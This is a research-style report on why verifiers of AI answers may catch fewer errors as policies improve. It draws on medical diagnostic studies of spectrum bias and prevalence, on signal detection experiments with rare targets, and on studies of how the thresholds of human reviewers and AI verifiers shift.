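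If the false-acceptance rate is rising because of selection, replacing the verifier with one that has different weaknesses would help. If it is rising because errors are subtler in general, a team needs a verifier that is better at finding them.

### When the rate stays flat or falls

The false-acceptance rate falls if subtle errors disappear faster than obvious ones. A policy might master difficult reasoning but still occasionally miscopy a number. If 90% of its remaining errors were obvious, 8% moderate and 2% subtle, the verifier in the example would accept 8.5% of them, about half the weak policy's rate. Training that concentrates on subtle errors could also lower the rate.

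Experiments that pair the same verifiers with weaker and stronger models have mostly found that the stronger models' errors are harder to catch. For example, Pandit and colleagues compared three leading models as verifiers, and all three were best at spotting errors in the work of the weakest of the three. It is therefore reasonable to expect, by default, that the false-acceptance rate will rise for verifiers that judge an answer by reading it, although the size of the rise will depend on the policy and the verifier.

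Harder questions can't replace answers from a stronger model in a verifier's test set. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often verifiers caught wrong answers to it. A weak model's errors on hard problems could still be mostly obvious.

A better verifier can compensate for subtler errors, but it may need to be much better. In the worked example, the verifier would have to accept only 14% of subtle errors, down from 80%, to bring the strong policy's false-acceptance rate back to 17.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve more problems are generally better verifiers too. On hard problems, however, stronger models were barely better at verification than weaker ones. Their balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subjects.

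The argument is weaker for checkers that compare the final answer with an answer key. If the correct answer is 12, a checker that works properly rejects 13 however persuasive the derivation is. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that such checkers become less accurate as the policy changes, because most of the evidence comes from a verifier that had no answer key. But even a simple checker can have a weakness that matters more for better policies. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A policy that counts carefully and makes a single slip at the end would benefit from this flaw much more often than one that guesses wildly.

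### What happens to correct answers

The false-alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of correct answers. As a policy improves, the mix of correct answers changes in two ways: one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

On the same questions, a stronger model's correct answers are a little easier to recognise. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted most correct answers from weak models and a slightly larger share from strong ones. This agrees with the Brenner and Gefeller model, in which correct answers move away from the line.

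But a stronger policy also gets more of the hard questions right, and verifiers are worse at recognising correct answers to those. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often write their own solution and compare it with the answer they are checking. If the verifier's solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer because the two differ. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such an error.

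Gupta and Joshi report that one AI verifier rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose 2% of a policy's correct answers are to problems from the hardest quarter and the rest are to problems from the easiest. The verifier's false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, would be 1.6%. If the policy improves until 20% of its correct answers are to the hardest problems, the rate rises to 10.3%. If the policy's errors also become subtler, the verifier would accept more of them while rejecting more of the correct answers, which can't happen in the Brenner and Gefeller model.

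### Label shift and changes within a class

A pure prevalence shift assumes label shift, which is also called prior probability shift, target shift or global drift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). The three-kinds example is a sub-population shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as a change in the weights of a mixture whose components stay the same. Label shift is the special case in which the weights of all kinds of error change by the same factor.

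Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease shows itself in the body. They warn that, unlike a prevalence shift, it can't be corrected without strong assumptions about what has changed.

The kind of shift to expect depends on whether editing an input could change its label. If it could, the input causes the label. Altering a photograph of a patient's skin would not change the biopsy result, so the disease causes the appearance. Editing an AI model's answer can turn it from right to wrong, so the answer causes its label, and there is no general reason for wrong answers to look the same when a different model writes them.

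Whether a particular answer to a particular question is right doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. Researchers call this assumption covariate shift. Under it, a perfect verifier would remain perfect for every policy, but an imperfect verifier's error rate can change because it depends on which answers the verifier receives.

A compromise is to assume that wrong answers change only slightly. *RLSbench* (2023) calls this relaxed label shift. The share of each class can change freely, but the distance between the old and new examples within a class must stay below a small limit. If the distance is total variation, which runs from 0 to 1, the false-acceptance rate can't change by more than the limit. With a limit of 0.05, a rate of 17.5% could rise to 22.5% at most. The weak and strong policies in the worked example are 0.65 apart, so this assumption wouldn't help there.

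Mistaking subtler errors for a label shift can make a policy seem better than it is. Lipton and colleagues' method estimates the new error rate without labelling new answers, by combining a classifier's old error rates with how often it now gives each verdict. In the worked example, the verifier rejects 6.6% of the strong policy's answers. With the rates measured on the weak policy, the method would put the strong policy's error rate at 2.0%, but the true rate is 5%. The team would then expect 0.4% of accepted answers to be wrong, but the true figure is 3.4%. The verifier rejects few answers partly because it misses most of the errors, but under the method, a low rejection rate implies few errors.

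## Diagnostic tests whose accuracy changed with the patients tested

Many diagnostic tests did well in early studies and then disappointed the doctors who adopted them. In 1978 two physicians, Ransohoff and Feinstein, argued that this happened because the early studies had included too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. Researchers have since found the same problem with many other tests. In medicine, sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

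### A cancer marker, a urine dipstick and a stomach biopsy

One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel cancers produce. The Montreal group that developed the test found CEA in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, but not in healthy people or patients with diseases of other organs. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown (1972), in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, then tried a modified version on 154 people at the Cleveland Clinic. It detected 46 of 56 colorectal cancers (82%), but was also positive in 28 of 38 patients with an inflamed bowel and no sign of cancer.

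The Montreal laboratory tested six of the same colitis samples and all six were positive there too, so the Cleveland laboratory's technique doesn't explain these false alarms. The choice of patients might explain them. Another group had tested 41 people with colitis, and only one tested positive, who turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues pointed out that most of that group's patients were outpatients, whereas their own were extremely ill and needed surgery.

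The test's sensitivity also depends on the patients. According to Patient.info's *Carcinoembryonic antigen*, CEA exceeds a common cut-off in 3% of patients with Dukes' stage A tumours (the earliest stage), 25% of those with stage B, 45% with stage C and 65% with stage D. In a hospital where every patient had stage D cancer, the test's sensitivity would be 65%. In a screening programme that found equal numbers of stage A and stage B tumours, it would be 14%. This is the weighted average from the previous section, with stages of cancer in place of kinds of error.

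*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs and colleagues, 1992) looked for this effect in the dipstick test for urinary tract infection. The study included 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, each patient's doctor recorded the symptoms and estimated the chance of an infection. Laboratory staff who didn't know the doctor's assessment then ran the dipstick test and grew a culture, which was the reference standard.

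The dipstick caught 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the chance of infection above 50%, but 56% among the other 259, who had fewer typical symptoms. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, since the first group's starts at 82% and the second group's ends at 79%.

In the dipstick study, the patients with more typical symptoms presumably also had more infections, so prevalence and case mix changed together. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) found a large difference in sensitivity between two groups with nearly the same prevalence. They used a microscope to look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach biopsies from patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. The reference standard was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

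| | Portugal | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 106 | 102 |
| Infected according to PCR | 104 (98%) | 95 (93%) |
| Infections found under the microscope | 100 (96%) | 63 (66%) |
| Share of infections found by both methods that were mild | 5% | 21% |

The same experienced pathologists examined both sets of samples. Lunet and colleagues think the pathologists missed more infections in Mozambique because more of the infections there were light. The laboratories had prepared the DNA samples for PCR differently in the two countries, but Lunet and colleagues argue that if PCR had missed some infections in Mozambique, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower.

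The infection rate among the Mozambican patients was 64% by microscopy alone and 93% by PCR.

### A heart scan whose specificity fell after doctors adopted it

Exercise radionuclide ventriculography is a heart scan that uses a radioactive tracer in the blood to measure the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The ejection fraction usually rises when a healthy person exercises, and early researchers counted a rise of at least 5% as normal. Brady, Thrall and colleagues (1979), in *Exercise radionuclide ventriculography*, gave the scan to 89 patients who also had an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. The scan was abnormal in 65 of the 70 patients with diseased arteries and in none of those with normal arteries, a specificity of 100%.

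Later studies found many more false alarms. In 1983 Rozanski and colleagues described the scan's declining specificity and attributed it to changes in the patients tested. Early researchers had set the standard for a normal result using healthy volunteers and people unlikely to have heart disease, whereas doctors ordinarily order the scan for people with symptoms. *Ejection fraction response to exercise in patients with chest pain* reports that the response varied so widely among 60 people with chest pain but normal coronary arteries that it was unreliable for diagnosing coronary disease. In another group of 854 patients, the readings of the 297 without significant disease overlapped considerably with those of the 557 who had it.

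Doctors' decisions after the scan could also have lowered the measured specificity. Researchers can calculate specificity only for patients who have an angiogram, and doctors are more likely to order one after an abnormal scan. Suppose 1,000 people with healthy arteries have the scan, and its true specificity is 90%, so it wrongly flags 100 of them and clears 900. If doctors send 80% of the flagged patients and 10% of the cleared ones for an angiogram, the study will contain 80 false alarms and 90 correct results, for a measured specificity of 53%.

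Horton and Gordon (1984) raised this objection to Rozanski and colleagues' paper in *Specificity of Exercise Radionuclide Ventriculography*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They hoped that a normal scan had spared at least some patients an angiogram. If so, nobody could know how many normal results had been correct, or whether the scan's true specificity had declined at all. The measured specificity did fall after doctors adopted the scan, but it is unclear how much of the decline came from harder patients and how much from the choice of whom to examine further.

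Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call this selection partial verification bias. This bias usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. They describe a study of 1,366 children who all had surgery for suspected appendicitis. Of those with appendicitis, 96% had pain in the lower right abdomen, but so did 95% of those without appendicitis. The pain looks useless for diagnosis in these figures because surgeons rarely operated on children without this pain.

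In the same way, if people labelled mainly the answers a verifier rejected, its detection rate and false-alarm rate would both look higher than they are.

### Pooled evidence on prevalence

These tests might be exceptions, so researchers have looked for the same pattern in large collections of studies, comparing studies of the same test that had different proportions of sick patients. Two such analyses, published in 2013 and 2023, excluded studies in which the investigators had set that proportion themselves.

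The 2013 analysis covered 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, each of a single test. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in eight of the 23. In all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common. Sensitivity was significantly higher in two of them, but showed no consistent pattern across all 23. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, estimated sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points. For a CT scan for blood clots in the lungs, sensitivity was 69% where a quarter of the patients had a clot and 98% where 82% did. Specificity fell from 97% to 58% over the same range.

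The 2023 analysis was far larger, with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. The researchers divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. In the highest group, the odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times the odds in the lowest group. The odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. The table applies the published odds ratios to a hypothetical test that, in the lowest group, misses 20% of cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people.

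| Prevalence group | Odds ratio for detecting a sick person | Share of cases missed | Odds ratio for clearing a healthy person | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| Second | 1.17 | 18% | 0.74 | 13% |
| Third | 1.32 | 16% | 0.65 | 15% |
| Highest | 1.47 | 15% | 0.47 | 19% |

In the table, the average share of missed cases is about five percentage points higher where the disease is rare than where it is common. That is much less than the 36-point difference between the two groups in the dipstick study. The average could be a poor guide to any particular test, since some tests in the 2013 analysis hardly varied and others varied enormously.

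The two analyses agree about specificity but differ on sensitivity, probably because of their size. A study can estimate sensitivity only from its sick participants, who are often a minority, so the 416 studies in the 2013 analysis may have been too few to reveal a modest average effect. The 2023 paper tentatively gives the same explanation. The lack of a consistent pattern in 2013 also doesn't mean that sensitivity was constant, since it changed by 29 points for the lung scan.

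Prevalence itself doesn't cause these changes, since adding healthy people to a study doesn't change sensitivity. Something else must affect both how common the disease is and how easy it is to detect, and referral is a likely candidate. Family doctors send people with worrying symptoms to specialists, so a specialist's patients are more often ill and more severely ill. The specialist's patients without the disease are also harder to distinguish from those with it, because their symptoms are similar. In the 2013 analysis, prevalence was linked to specificity more often than to sensitivity, and the researchers inferred that prevalence mainly reflects differences among the people without the disease.

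They also checked whether anything else explained the differences in specificity better than prevalence did, including the type of clinic, the route of referral and whether a study had excluded patients who were hard to diagnose. Prevalence was the best predictor in six of the seven meta-analyses where they could make the comparison. This could be because it reflects many differences between patients that nobody recorded.

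They therefore advise doctors to look for studies with a prevalence close to that among their own patients. Suppose 30% of a doctor's patients with suspected lung clots have one. Figures from studies at that prevalence give an 89% chance of a clot after a positive CT scan. Figures from studies where 57% of patients had a clot give 73%, even after adjusting for the lower prevalence. Similarly, a large fall in a policy's error rate is a reason to test the verifier again, although the fall doesn't show how much the detection rate has changed.

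Case mix might not explain the whole pattern. If clinics with many sick patients set a lower cut-off for a positive result, their tests would have higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Test readers who expect to find disease could produce the same pattern. The Brenner and Gefeller model also predicts this pattern.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Mistakes in the reference standard can make a test's measured sensitivity vary with prevalence, even if patients in each group are equally easy to diagnose. Suppose a test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, but the reference standard wrongly labels 2% of healthy people as sick. The table shows what researchers would measure in two groups of 10,000 people if the test and the reference standard made unrelated mistakes.

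| | Half are sick | 2% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 5,000 | 200 |
| Healthy but labelled sick | 100 | 196 |
| Labelled sick and flagged by the test | 4,505 | 190 |
| Measured sensitivity | 88% | 48% |

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but when the disease is rare, almost half of the people labelled sick are healthy, and the test's correct negative results for them are counted as misses. Graders of AI answers could cause the same problem. If they marked 2% of correct answers as wrong, and the policy erred 2% of the time, about half of the answers marked wrong would be correct. A good verifier would accept most of these, so its measured false-acceptance rate would be far too high. A rise in that rate is therefore weak evidence that the policy's errors have become subtler, unless someone has checked the labels.

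The measured sensitivity can also be too high if the test and the reference standard miss the same cases. Kohn and colleagues give the example of PCR tests for whooping cough. PCR detected five of the eight infections found by bacterial culture, the traditional standard, for a sensitivity of 62.5%. When researchers also used a blood test to establish who was infected, they counted 27 infections, of which PCR had detected 10, or 37%. Culture had missed most of the infections that PCR missed. Similarly, if graders overlook the same subtle errors as a verifier, they count the answers containing those errors as correct, and the verifier's measured accuracy is too high.

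### Clear-cut cases and healthy controls

The closest medical counterpart to a balanced test set is a case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with the disease and people without it separately. They decide how many of each to include, so the study can't measure how common the disease is or what share of positive results are correct.

Some researchers report the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease, even when they chose how many patients with and without it to include. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal abscess, a rare infection, that compared 63 patients who had one with 126 who had back pain from other causes. Five of the patients with an abscess and one of the others had all three classic symptoms, so the researchers reported that 83% of people with all three have an abscess. But they had chosen two controls for each case, so the 83% holds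 only if a third of patients with back pain have an abscess. If 1% of them do, it falls to about 9%.

Sampling people with and without the condition separately doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity if each group is randomly drawn from the patients who will have the test. But researchers often compare patients whose condition is obvious with healthy people. Kohn and colleagues call these groups the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". The severe cases inflate sensitivity, and the very healthy controls inflate specificity.

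Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have an infection, the case-control figures imply that 78% of positive results are right, but the population figures imply 50%. Among patients who test negative, the case-control figures imply that 0.3% are infected, and the population figures imply 3.3%. A doctor who relied on the case-control figures would underestimate the risk of infection after a negative result by a factor of almost ten, despite using the right prevalence.

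Leaving out a small group of difficult patients can change a test's measured accuracy. Kohn and colleagues discuss a blood test for acute heart failure that had a specificity of 76% in 842 people who were short of breath for other reasons. Seventy-two of them had a chronic heart problem that tends to raise the test reading. Excluding those 72, about 9% of the group, would have raised the specificity to about 82% and cut the false-alarm rate by a quarter.

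Two studies of a bedside ultrasound scan for leg clots found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95% in 146 patients. A third study, of 183 patients, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. It enrolled consecutive patients, and the person doing the scan had to choose positive or negative even when the image was unclear. The first two studies used patients who happened to be available and may have left out unclear scans, which would explain some of the difference.

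Checking this explanation directly requires measuring accuracy on the same set of samples with and without the unclear ones. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues did this for COVID-19 antibody tests in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (2021), using blood from 856 people in a random population sample from one German district. Their reference standard measured how well each sample neutralised a harmless virus carrying the coronavirus's spike protein. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate readings, weighted the results to match the full population sample, and recalculated each test's accuracy. They set the exclusion limits in advance and ran the comparison only once.

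| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Gain after removing intermediate samples |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | nearly 10 points |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 9 points |
| Roche N | about 93% | about 7 points |
| Roche S | 97.2% | 2 points |

The YHLO test would miss about 15% of positive samples in the population but only about 5% of the clear-cut ones. After the exclusions, the tests' accuracy closely matched the manufacturers' figures, although neither the tests nor the blood had changed. An AI benchmark that discards answers on which graders disagree could make a verifier look better in the same way, because those answers are probably harder for the verifier too.

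The effect varied by test. Removing the difficult samples raised the Roche S test's sensitivity by only two points, because the test already detected nearly all of them. Specificity barely changed for either Roche test.

Enrolling people before anyone knows who is infected avoids hand-picked cases, but the results can still mislead if those people differ from the ones the test will be used on. Manten, Katzenschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, reviewed 117 studies of COVID-19 tests, only 32 of which were case-control studies. The tests detected 79.9% of infections in people with symptoms and 50.3% in people without, although the second estimate is imprecise. In samples with a very high viral load, they detected 99.6%. Specificity was high in people with and without symptoms. Even a well-designed study of people with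 symptoms would therefore overestimate the share of infections the test would catch in routine screening of staff without symptoms.

A case-control study can still be informative when a test does badly. Kohn and colleagues point out that if a test often gives false alarms in healthy student volunteers, it will have a serious problem with real patients whose illnesses resemble the disease. Similarly, a verifier that misses many of a weak model's obvious errors is a poor candidate for checking a strong model, but a high score on the same set doesn't show how well it would check the strong model.

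### A flaw in the study or a fact about the test

Researchers disagree about what to call these differences. Lachs and colleagues say a test has "spectrum bias" if its sensitivity or specificity varies between patients with different symptoms. Mulherin and Miller, and later Usher-Smith and colleagues, prefer "spectrum effect". A bias is normally an error in a study, but the dipstick really did miss more infections in people with fewer symptoms. Lachs and colleagues reported a separate sensitivity for each group, so their study contained no such error.

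Suppose instead that they had recruited only patients with typical symptoms, measured a sensitivity of 92% and recommended the dipstick for everyone. That figure would be correct for the patients studied but too high for many of the patients who would have the test. The test's sensitivity really does vary between groups, and the error is applying one group's figure to another. Lunet and colleagues similarly distinguish differences caused by flawed studies from true differences between populations, like the one they found between Portugal and Mozambique.

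Elie and Coste instead call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between patient groups a spectrum effect, and reserve "spectrum bias" for differences that also change the likelihood ratios, the factors by which a result changes the odds of disease. In their study of cervical smear tests, a normal result multiplied the odds of an abnormality by 0.32 in routine screening but by 0.12 in women referred to a clinic. About 5% of the screened women had an abnormality, and after a normal smear the chance fell to about 1.8%. A doctor who used the clinic's ratio would have estimated 0.7%.

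Part of the difference between the two settings arose because the people reading the slides knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the slides without knowing it, the gap in sensitivity shrank from 23 points to 14.

After adjusting for other factors, Elie and Coste found that a woman's age affected the sensitivity or specificity of these ordinary readings but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios. By their definition, this is a spectrum effect without a bias. But if a test does better than chance, its two likelihood ratios together determine its sensitivity and specificity, so a change in either one requires a change in at least one ratio. Such an effect therefore means that the ratios changed too little for the study to detect.

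*Spectrum bias* (2008), a paper for family doctors, recommends that researchers test every relevant subgroup or, if they can't, state which kinds of patients they studied. The main obstacle is getting enough cases in each subgroup. Few researchers have followed this advice. Of the 92 systematic reviews behind the 2023 analysis, only 14 discussed whether the spectrum of patients might affect a test's accuracy, and seven compared results at different levels of prevalence.

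## How people and models check when errors are rare

A checker may catch a smaller share of errors when they become rare, even if each error is as easy to see as before. When people look for something that rarely appears, they often become less willing to report it. An AI verifier's threshold for rejecting an answer can also shift, but usually for other reasons.

### Discrimination and criterion

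Signal detection theory uses two numbers to describe a checker. The first, d′, measures how well it tells wrong answers from correct ones. Psychologists call this sensitivity, but it differs from a medical test's sensitivity, so "discrimination" is a safer name. The second, the criterion c, measures how much suspicion the checker needs before it rejects an answer, so a higher c means a more lenient checker.

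d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A verifier that detects 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. If c rose by 0.5 and d′ stayed the same, it would detect only 63% of wrong answers and reject 3.7% of correct ones.

The best threshold for flagging an answer as wrong becomes more lenient as errors become rarer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and d′ is 2.12, a checker using the best threshold misses 14% of wrong answers when half of all answers are wrong, 63% when 5% are wrong and 86% when 1% are. Even if a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the checker still misses about half the errors at a 1% error rate. So a person who becomes more lenient isn't necessarily careless, but a team that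 measured that person's detection rate on a balanced set would overestimate the share of errors the person catches in use.

### Rare targets and rare cancers

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. People missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues later found it in a simulated baggage check, where people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they became more willing to judge a bag safe.

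Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists do the same at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to a hospital's routine screening, 50 that showed cancer and 50 from women who stayed free of it for at least two years. One of 14 radiologists read each case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

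| Same 100 mammograms | Routine screening (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. Together, the six laboratory readers found all 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in routine screening, and seven of those were found by every reader.

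A change of threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The published rates imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the threshold had moved, a miss rate of 30% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, half the rate that Evans and colleagues measured. The radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy mammograms during routine work, though fifty healthy mammograms are too few to be sure.

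The setting changed along with the prevalence and could account for some of the difference. Evans and colleagues considered the ideal experiment impossible. Radiologists would immediately notice if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy mammograms.

### Why another study found no effect

In a 2003 laboratory study by Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 14 readers examined cases for three chest abnormalities at five levels of prevalence. The highest levels were 21% to 28% and the lowest 2% to 3%. The area under the ROC curve didn't change significantly with prevalence, so the researchers reported no effect.

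That area summarises performance at every possible threshold. A reader who only becomes more lenient moves along the same curve, so the area stays the same. The 2003 result is therefore evidence that rarity didn't impair discrimination, but it can't rule out a change of threshold.

A later reanalysis, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, did find that the readers' confidence ratings changed, but in the opposite direction. When abnormalities were rarer, readers were on average more confident that one was present. For lung nodules, the average rating rose from 52.6 to 57.6 in cases with a nodule and from 15.4 to 20.1 in cases without one. At a fixed cut-off, higher ratings would mean fewer misses and more false alarms.

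Feedback may explain why people sometimes become more lenient and sometimes stricter when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots were on the blue side in the first 200 trials, and 10% were in the next 400. Once blue became rare, people who were told after every answer whether they were right called fewer ambiguous dots blue, while those who got no feedback called more of them blue. Their ability to tell blue from purple stayed about the same in both conditions.

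Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate. With feedback, people see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more reluctant to say "blue". Wolfe tested a much larger group of 803 people in *How one block of trials influences the next*. People who received feedback missed more melanomas when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, the effect reversed, but the reversal was not significant.

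This would fit the ratings in Gur and Rockette's study if the readers received no feedback. Radiologists in a clinic get some feedback because they can learn the results of the follow-up tests they order, and in screening most of those results are negative.

People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of each block was cancerous but got no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote raised the miss rate slightly, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

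Some misses have nothing to do with a threshold. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with feedback, when targets were rare, people answered faster and sometimes missed even the clearest ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared 60 people's searches for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they are right, telling reviewers to be stricter would mainly produce more false alarms.

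### People who check AI output

A person who reviews a good model's answers is in a similar position to a screening radiologist. Most answers are correct, and the reviewer is more likely to hear about false alarms than about misses, because someone usually rechecks a correct answer that was rejected and finds nothing wrong, while a wrong answer that was accepted may never be noticed. This feedback should make reviewers more lenient over time.

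Reviewers also miss errors for other reasons. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped those whose checks showed no sign of trouble.

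That experiment compared kinds of error and did not test how often errors occurred. The experiments that varied frequency mostly used images and simple displays, so the size of the effect on people who review proofs, code or summaries is uncertain. A reviewer who reads a proof line by line might be less affected than someone who glances at a blood cell.

The closest evidence from AI development comes from data labelling. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known labels and came with feedback, and the researchers varied how many of these showed cancerous cells. Among the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells in every condition.

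When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the same unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Balanced feedback can therefore make people flag more items when errors are rare.

Rare errors could also affect the people who grade answers for a verifier's reference standard. If they grade an unselected sample from a strong policy, they may miss a larger share of the errors than they would in a balanced set. When the verifier correctly rejects an answer whose error they missed, the study will count the rejection as a false alarm.

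### Verifiers that are AI models

An AI verifier that receives each answer in a new conversation has no record of earlier answers, so a long run of correct ones can't make it more lenient. Its threshold for flagging an error depends on its training and prompt. Testing it on a balanced set doesn't by itself change that threshold, though it might change a person's.

A verifier can learn a threshold from its training data. If it was trained on a set of answers with half of them wrong, it will be too strict for a policy that rarely errs unless someone adjusts its scores. Human labels can also pass on a threshold. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, combined yes-or-no labels from nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells when feedback matched the true 20% rate. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

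Stating an error rate in the prompt can also move the threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. When the prompt put the share of AI texts at 80% instead of 20%, the models' threshold shifted in 48 of 72 comparisons. That change should multiply an ideal judge's odds that any given text was AI-written by 16. Base models changed their odds by less, and most of the versions trained as assistants by more. If verifiers respond in the same way, a prompt that describes errors as rare could make them too lenient. However, the models were often no better than chance at recognising AI texts, and a verifier with stronger evidence might depend less on the stated rate.

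Earlier work in the same conversation can change the threshold, even without any mention of error rates. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open models to check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In one condition, the model had already checked a different solution in the same conversation and then responded to a request to repair it. The new task was worded identically in every condition.

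The episode lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, across all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. The table instead shows the change compared with no earlier conversation, for the main wording.

| Verifier | False-alarm rate: before → after | False-acceptance rate: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% |
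| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% |

The criterion became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was significant after correction, although the study was only half as sensitive to those changes. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations because false alarms fell by more than detection did. Someone who looked only at balanced accuracy would conclude that the verifiers had improved, even though Ministral now accepted over a third more of the wrong solutions.

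The leniency was probably an improvement. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 to be plainly mistaken. If 1% of solutions were wrong, Ministral would avoid more than 500 false alarms for each extra error it accepted. But the change was an accidental result of how the conversation was arranged, and the team might need a stricter reviewer. The effect also varies between models. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, their false-alarm rates were already about 6%, and the episode lowered them by only about one percentage point compared with the unrelated exchange. A Gemma model that the researchers had excluded because instructions didn't change its false-alarm rate became slightly stricter after the episode.

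After finding an error, Ministral became even more lenient, with a false-alarm rate 4 to 6 points lower than after an ordinary episode. This doesn't look like the low-prevalence effect in people, because a checker that adjusted to how common errors seemed should become stricter after finding one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri caution that the two kinds of episode also differed in content and difficulty.

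A study by Temkit (2026) is closer to the human case. Across 84,088 calls to 12 models, judgments drifted slightly toward the positive or negative tone of the preceding conversation, though the drift was no larger after 50 turns than after five. A verifier that checks a long batch of mostly correct answers in one conversation might therefore accept doubtful ones more readily.

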